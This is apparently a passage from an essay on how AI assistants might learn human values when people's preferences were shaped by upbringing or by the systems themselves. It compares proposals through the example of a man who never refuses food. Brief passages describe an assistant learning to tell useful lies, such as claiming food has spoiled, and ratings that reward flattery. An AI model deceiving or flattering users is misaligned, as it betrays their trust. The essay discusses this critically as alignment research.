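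But a machine can adapt much faster than a television network. Rede Globo broadcast the same novela to all its viewers, and its writers could only guess what any one of them would respond to. A feed can show each viewer something different and adjust it after every click. The evidence on tailored messages is mixed, so we shouldn't assume that this makes each message far more persuasive. But a recommender can try thousands of small variations and keep whichever ones hold people's attention, without any model of their psychology.

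Scale also matters. A teacher with eccentric opinions influences one class, whose parents and other teachers may disagree with her, and Nussbaum thought such disagreement helps people question what they have learned. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. When OpenAI changed GPT-4o, the new manner reached its users within two days, and they had no other chatbot to compare it with unless they also used another company's. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the companies that build the most persuasive models could decide which positions those models argue for.

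A feed or chatbot can also shape the evidence its developer uses to judge it. If the developer relies on clicks and ratings, that evidence comes from the people the system has influenced. Shops have the same problem when they treat sales as proof that customers are better off. By contrast, the pupil's parents can listen to her play, and an examiner who has never met the teacher can grade her. To judge a feed, chatbot or shop, an observer needs a comparison with people who weren't exposed to its influence, or a measure of how the exposed people are doing that doesn't depend on their approval, such as a blood pressure reading from Alice's doctor.

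## Proposals for learning values when preferences are shaped by others

Marek's grandmother survived a famine and taught him never to refuse food. At forty, he still eats whatever anyone offers him and often goes home uncomfortably full. Suppose he asks an AI assistant to plan his meals and answer his invitations. The assistant has a record of 300 offers of food, all of which he accepted. If it fits a reward function to that record in the usual way, it will infer that he wants a great deal of food and will accept even more on his behalf.

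Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed other targets for such an assistant. The table lists five, with the evidence for each.

| Proposal | What the assistant should follow | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Informed preferences | What Marek would want if he knew the facts and considered them vividly | A small test with a video game |
| Reasons behind choices | What Marek thinks worth paying attention to when he chooses | A trial with 500 people, which did not train a model |
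| Role-based norms | Standards for a good assistant that the people affected could agree on | Partly in use, but the full proposal is only argued for |
| Governed change | Limits on how the assistant may change Marek | Only argued for |
| Independent standards | What people need, or accuracy and honesty, whatever they prefer | Only argued for as a complete target |

### What he would want if he knew more

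Richard Brandt's test for irrational desires, which Nussbaum criticised, is a version of the first proposal. He set it out in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) and called it "cognitive psychotherapy". The person must bring the facts to mind as vividly as possible, at moments when they bear on the desire, and nobody may praise, blame or reward him. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this process or arise from it. Epicurus's students also went over facts about their desires, but their teacher told them which desires to give up.

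When someone offers Marek a second helping, he might remind himself how full he is, that the leftovers will go in the fridge, and that hosts haven't minded when other guests stopped eating. If his urge to accept faded, the assistant could disregard it, and otherwise should respect it. But some desires may survive only because people learned them so early. Brandt accepted that his definition makes these rational too, so Marek's urge could count as rational just because his grandmother taught it to him when he was young enough.

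Peter Railton's "Moral Realism" (1986) relies on an imaginary adviser instead. Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country, craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body and situation and makes no mistakes in reasoning. On this account, what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, in this case clear fluids.

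Lonnie-Plus chooses for Lonnie as he actually is, and a fully informed Marek would likewise choose for the actual Marek. He might be able to turn down food without a second thought himself, but he would know that the actual Marek feels guilty for days after refusing, so he might advise him to start by asking for smaller helpings.

It is unclear whether these procedures uncover values or produce them. Allan Gibbard (1990) pointed out that someone who vividly imagined his companions' digestion might be unable to enjoy dinner with them. What he imagined would be true, but we wouldn't conclude that he had never really valued their company. David Velleman (1988) added that people can vividly represent the same facts in different ways, and these may arouse different desires. Photographs of the famine might strengthen Marek's urge to accept food, while a film about overeating might weaken it.

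We could test this by giving similar people the same facts in different orders. If they ended up with the same desires, the procedure would seem to be uncovering something about them. If the order made a lasting difference, whoever chose it would have helped to produce their desires, much as the first suggested price influenced the results in the experiments with the unpleasant noise.

A defender can reply that a value can be someone's own even if they didn't hold it beforehand. A man who first sees the sea at forty may come to love it, and nobody would call that love a mistake. This is a good reply, but the procedure then needs a justification other than revealing values the person already had. In a related objection, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a theory of preferences can't tell us what counts as "full information", so anyone applying it has to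 rely on outside judgements about what matters. Railton's adviser knows all the facts, so he doesn't have to select among them, but a real assistant would.

The assistant would also need data on what Marek believes, since his choices alone don't show this. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) tested a simple version of this idea with 12 people playing a spacecraft-landing game. Their program first used people's errors in pursuing known goals to infer how they thought the spacecraft moved. It could then help them do what they were trying to do. The test shows that a program can correct for one kind of false belief when it is given people's goals during training, but the assistant doesn't have this information about Marek.

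An easier method is to ask Marek what he would want if a certain belief turned out to be false. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) considers this better than using ordinary ratings, but warns that his existing beliefs may still influence the answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call informed preferences a partial solution because information explains only some changes in what people want, such as when someone stops wanting milk after learning that he is dehydrated. People's values also change through practice, drift or a new way of life, and the later values needn't be better informed than the earlier ones. If Marek married into a family that never pressed food on guests, he might lose his rule without learning any new fact about food.

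### Asking for the reasons

A second approach is to ask people what they pay attention to when they choose. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, define values as criteria that people use when choosing and that matter to them as more than a means to an end. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a close conversation. Only the second criterion expresses a value, because it reflects what they care about in the friendship.

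The researchers tried their method on 500 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and someone asking what weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what a good answer should take into account. If someone offered a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked what good thing the rule protected, or when the person had lived by it. It summarised the result on a "values card", which the participant could edit. About 97 per cent of participants ended up with a card.

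In the second stage, GPT-4 wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether each person had become wiser. When most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting network, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. Each arrow applied only in a certain context, such as advising someone in distress.

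To find the wisest values, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. A value scores highly if many arrows lead to it, especially from values that score highly themselves. If some people judge value A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, the support for A also raises D's score, even if nobody compared D with B.

The researchers wanted this method to give weight to experience without choosing experts in advance. They found 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in those conversations, "informed autonomy", rose to the top under PageRank as more people's judgements came in. It slipped slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. This one favourable example doesn't show that values drawn from experience usually rank highest.

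About 89 per cent of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89 per cent thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. People whose first answers sounded ideological were as likely as the others to say that the final values expressed what they cared about. The method also scored higher on the researchers' questions about legitimacy than Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public propose and vote on written principles for a chatbot.

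These figures measure satisfaction, so they can't show whether the interviews found values that participants already held. GPT-4 conducted the interviews and wrote the stories, which the researchers had designed to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Researchers could test this by showing other participants a story in which someone's values change in the opposite direction, and asking whether that change seems wiser too.

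Participants were about as likely to pick values from other questions (38.3 per cent) as values from their own question (38.2 per cent). The researchers take this as evidence that values apply beyond the question that prompted them. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the program chose which cards to show partly by their similarity to the participant's own value, so the cards shown from other questions were probably more relevant than most.

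Marek would begin the interview with his rule of never refusing food. If asked why the rule matters to him, he might say that he wants to notice the effort people put into a meal and let them look after him. The assistant could respect both wishes by accepting the invitation, asking for a small portion and reminding him to thank the cook. Other people could then judge whether someone who went from never refusing food to finding ways to thank the cook had become wiser.

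But his grandmother may have taught him the reason along with the rule, or he may have invented it during the interview, since people often construct preferences when asked for them. Klingefjord and colleagues reply that a value is harder to fake than a slogan because people have to describe how they apply it in their own choices. That helps against slogans, but Marek could describe how he applies his rule because he has done so thousands of times. Using the graph could correct his rule only if it included people who had learned something different. If everyone in it had grown up in his village, they might judge his rule the wisest.

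Edelman and colleagues generalise this approach. They want AI systems and institutions to use "thick models of value", which record the reasons for a value and its links to other values. A bare ranking leaves these out, and so does a written principle as vague as "The AI should be fun", which came out of a public consultation.

One proposal is to give values more structure, which a designer can do in four ways. The designer can limit what counts as a value, for example by leaving out whatever people want only as a means. A second way is to require a link to real situations or practices, and a third is to check that a value stays useful from many points of view. Finally, the designer can accept a new value only if it improves on an old one, perhaps by correcting an omission or by showing how to balance two conflicting values.

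With such a model, the assistant could tell where Marek's rule applies. If he accepts food to honour the cook, he has no reason to accept every free sample in a supermarket. A reward function fitted to his choices at dinner might predict that he wants the samples too.

Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are "still mostly theoretical". Their most developed example is the moral graph, which some of them created. Kanwal and Tran object that the proposal describes what coherent values would look like but gives no mechanism for training a system to follow them. Edelman and colleagues present their paper as a research programme, which is a fair answer for now. However, they list as an open question whether values gathered this way can guide an AI agent as its users would want.

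### Agreeing on what an assistant should do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI system should follow norms that suit its role, and that the people it affects should agree on those norms. The assistant would still learn what Marek likes, because it needs that information to do its job, but it would not look for Marek's true preferences and try to satisfy them.

They suggest that a good general assistant wouldn't assume that it knows someone's preferences, or that a preference from one situation carries over to another. When two options are hard to compare, it would help the person understand both and leave the choice to them. It would respect the person's values, let those values grow without manipulating them, and consider other people too.

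According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, developers already do part of this, since they often ask raters whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless. A rater can call an answer helpful without wanting it for herself, so her choices are evidence about a standard. In 2023 Anthropic also trained a chatbot on principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write and vote on, which shows that a developer can train a model on the public's norms. But a vote among a sample of one country's citizens falls far short of an agreement among everyone affected.

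Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't think the majority should always prevail. If most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, the copyright holders might still reasonably object, and could be given a veto. This follows the contractualism of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that we should live by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. For similar reasons, a developer might give more weight to the people a harmful answer would hurt most, who may also know more about the harm.

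Marek's assistant could follow these norms without deciding whether his rule is really his own. It would ask before accepting an invitation to a large dinner on his behalf, mention that he could decline, and drop the subject if he wanted to go. The approach also helps when Marek deals with somebody else's machine. A restaurant's ordering system might learn that he never refuses and offer him dessert three times a night. Diners could reasonably reject a norm that allows this, whether or not Marek minds.

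Kazeev and Phan object that people with bad values may negotiate an agreement that upholds those values. For example, Marek's neighbours might all agree that no assistant should help a guest refuse food. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that each person's objections count under a contractualist test, and a guest with diabetes would have a strong one. This answer works if everyone recognises the objection as reasonable. But if people have learned that a guest's health matters less than a cook's feelings, even the guest may not raise the objection. Somebody therefore still has to judge which objections are reasonable.

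### Governing the change

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran assume that an assistant will influence Marek whatever it does. They propose limits on how it may change him while it tries to improve his well-being. They divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain sort of person, and general values. Marek may want to stop eating while still being committed to being a good guest.

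They suggest five constraints. The assistant shouldn't increase conflict between the layers. Marek should be able to endorse the whole course of events when he looks back. The assistant should limit its influence on his preferences, and it shouldn't worsen factual errors that affect them. When it is unsure what he wants, it should keep his options open, for example by choosing a buffet.

The limit on influence shows how difficult it is to make such constraints precise. Let θₜ stand for Marek's preferences at time t. Kanwal and Tran compare the preferences he would have on average if the assistant followed its plan, π, with those he would have under some baseline, π₀:

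Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

Here E is an average over possible outcomes, and d measures the distance between the two averages. The assistant must keep Δ(t) below a fixed limit at every step, and the sum of Δ(t) over the whole period must not exceed a budget B.

Suppose we score how strongly Marek feels that he must accept food, from 0 to 10. The score would stay at 9 without the assistant, but with it, the score drops to 8 in the first month and stays there. The gap is 1 every month, so if B is 10, the assistant exceeds its budget in the eleventh month, although Marek hasn't changed since the first. Over a long enough period, the budget rules out any lasting change, however welcome, unless the baseline includes it too. Kanwal and Tran intend the limit on each step to restrict how quickly preferences change, but it only restricts how far they are from the baseline at any one time. It therefore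 treats a sudden drop of two points like a gradual one.

The other constraints also have problems. The assistant could reduce Marek's inner conflict by helping him refuse food or by teaching him to enjoy being overfull. He might endorse either one afterwards, and Carroll and his colleagues found this same weakness in relying on a person's final preferences.

The most serious problem is choosing the baseline. If it is Marek's life without the assistant, the constraint protects whatever his grandmother taught him. Kanwal and Tran concede that this kind of baseline is inadequate when people's existing preferences reflect structural harm, such as discrimination or addiction. They allow other baselines, and suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor. That solves the problem of the budget for a teacher, but choosing a suitable baseline requires already having a view about which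 changes are good.

Kanwal and Tran report no experiment on their framework. The nearest test is the simulation in which a penalty for shifting users' tastes kept a recommender from exploiting them. They also mention their earlier finding that students' preferences about education can rest on mistaken theories of learning, and that correcting the mistakes changes the preferences. This supports their concern with factual errors. If Marek wrongly believes his hosts would be hurt, the assistant may correct him, even if it may not try to talk him out of valuing hospitality.

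### Standards that don't depend on preference

Nussbaum's list of capabilities would let an assistant judge some outcomes without settling what Marek prefers. The list includes bodily health, which covers adequate nourishment, and practical reason, the ability to form and reflect on one's own view of a good life. To apply it, the assistant would need data on how Marek is doing, such as his blood pressure, and on what he is able to do, such as whether he could turn down a dish that would make him ill. If he couldn't, he would lack an ability he needs, even if he never complained.

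Nussbaum answers the charge of paternalism by saying that people should be free not to use an ability. That reply suits this case well, since the assistant could help Marek practise a polite refusal and then let him accept every dinner he is offered. London and Heidari (2024), whom Edelman and colleagues cite, give a formal account of AI assistance in terms of capabilities, which separates help that advances a person's life plans from trivial help. But a formal account doesn't show that a machine can measure capabilities reliably, and practical reason is much harder to measure than blood pressure.

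In their paper, Kazeev and Phan propose different standards for aligning AI "to our aspirations, not our flaws". They want an AI system to be as competent as possible while remaining accurate, honest and lawful. Since ratings can reward flattery, they would measure accuracy by forecasting scores and competence by results chosen in advance, such as whether a medical recommendation helped the patient. They would let systems that meet these standards adapt to different cultures and values.

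They require the system to be honest because one that aimed only at good results would learn to tell useful lies. It might exaggerate someone's chances to get him to train for a marathon, and Marek's assistant could stop him overeating by claiming that the fish had gone off. Under their proposal, the assistant may choose what to emphasise and when to speak, as a tactful doctor does, but it may not lie to him.

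These standards would improve the assistant's answers without settling what Marek should do. If he asks whether the cook will be offended, it must answer accurately. Kazeev and Phan leave open whether the cook's pleasure is worth an uncomfortable evening, which is a question about values. They say that the user's goal determines what counts as a competent answer, but we don't know whether Marek's goal is to be a good guest, to feel well or to obey his grandmother. We therefore still have the original problem of working out what he wants.

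Kazeev and Phan's argument also relies partly on preferences, since they defend the minimum as what people would want from AI on reflection. Someone might reflect and still prefer a comforting lie. They can correctly reply that a forecast's accuracy doesn't depend on what anyone wants, but this doesn't explain why accuracy should take priority over comfort. The evidence they cite on flattery supports their criticism of ratings, but they don't report testing a system trained on their whole proposal.

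### The case for watching what people do

Most of the papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed used preferences in place of values. One practical reason to do this is that choices are easy to record. A website collects clicks while people use it, but interviewing 500 people for the moral graph took 15 minutes each, about 125 hours in total, and covered only three questions.

Choices are also hard to fake when they require money or effort. Marek can easily tell an interviewer that he cares about his health, but we have better reason to believe him if he pays for a gym and goes every week. Whoever controls his options can still influence what he chooses, though. A restaurant can get a sincere "yes" by offering him one more dessert.

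A third reason for the assistant to follow Marek's choices is respect, since nobody then has to declare his upbringing defective or claim to know better than he does how he should treat his hosts. All five proposals rely on someone else's judgement, whether about which facts he should consider, how to interview him, whose objections are reasonable, what baseline to use or what belongs on the list, and the people making those judgements were shaped by their own upbringing. If they are wrong about Marek, his main protection is his freedom to ignore their advice, and the assistant can learn from his choice when he does.

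Marek was always going to accept food when offered it, so the assistant can learn no more about his tastes from 300 acceptances than from one. It could learn more from choices that the rule against refusing food doesn't apply to. When nobody is offering him anything, he has to decide for himself how much to order, and when a host asks him to pick one of two dishes, he can choose without refusing food.

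If he orders half portions whenever he eats alone, the assistant has good evidence that he accepts large helpings for some reason other than appetite. It could show him both records and ask what he wants it to tell his next host.
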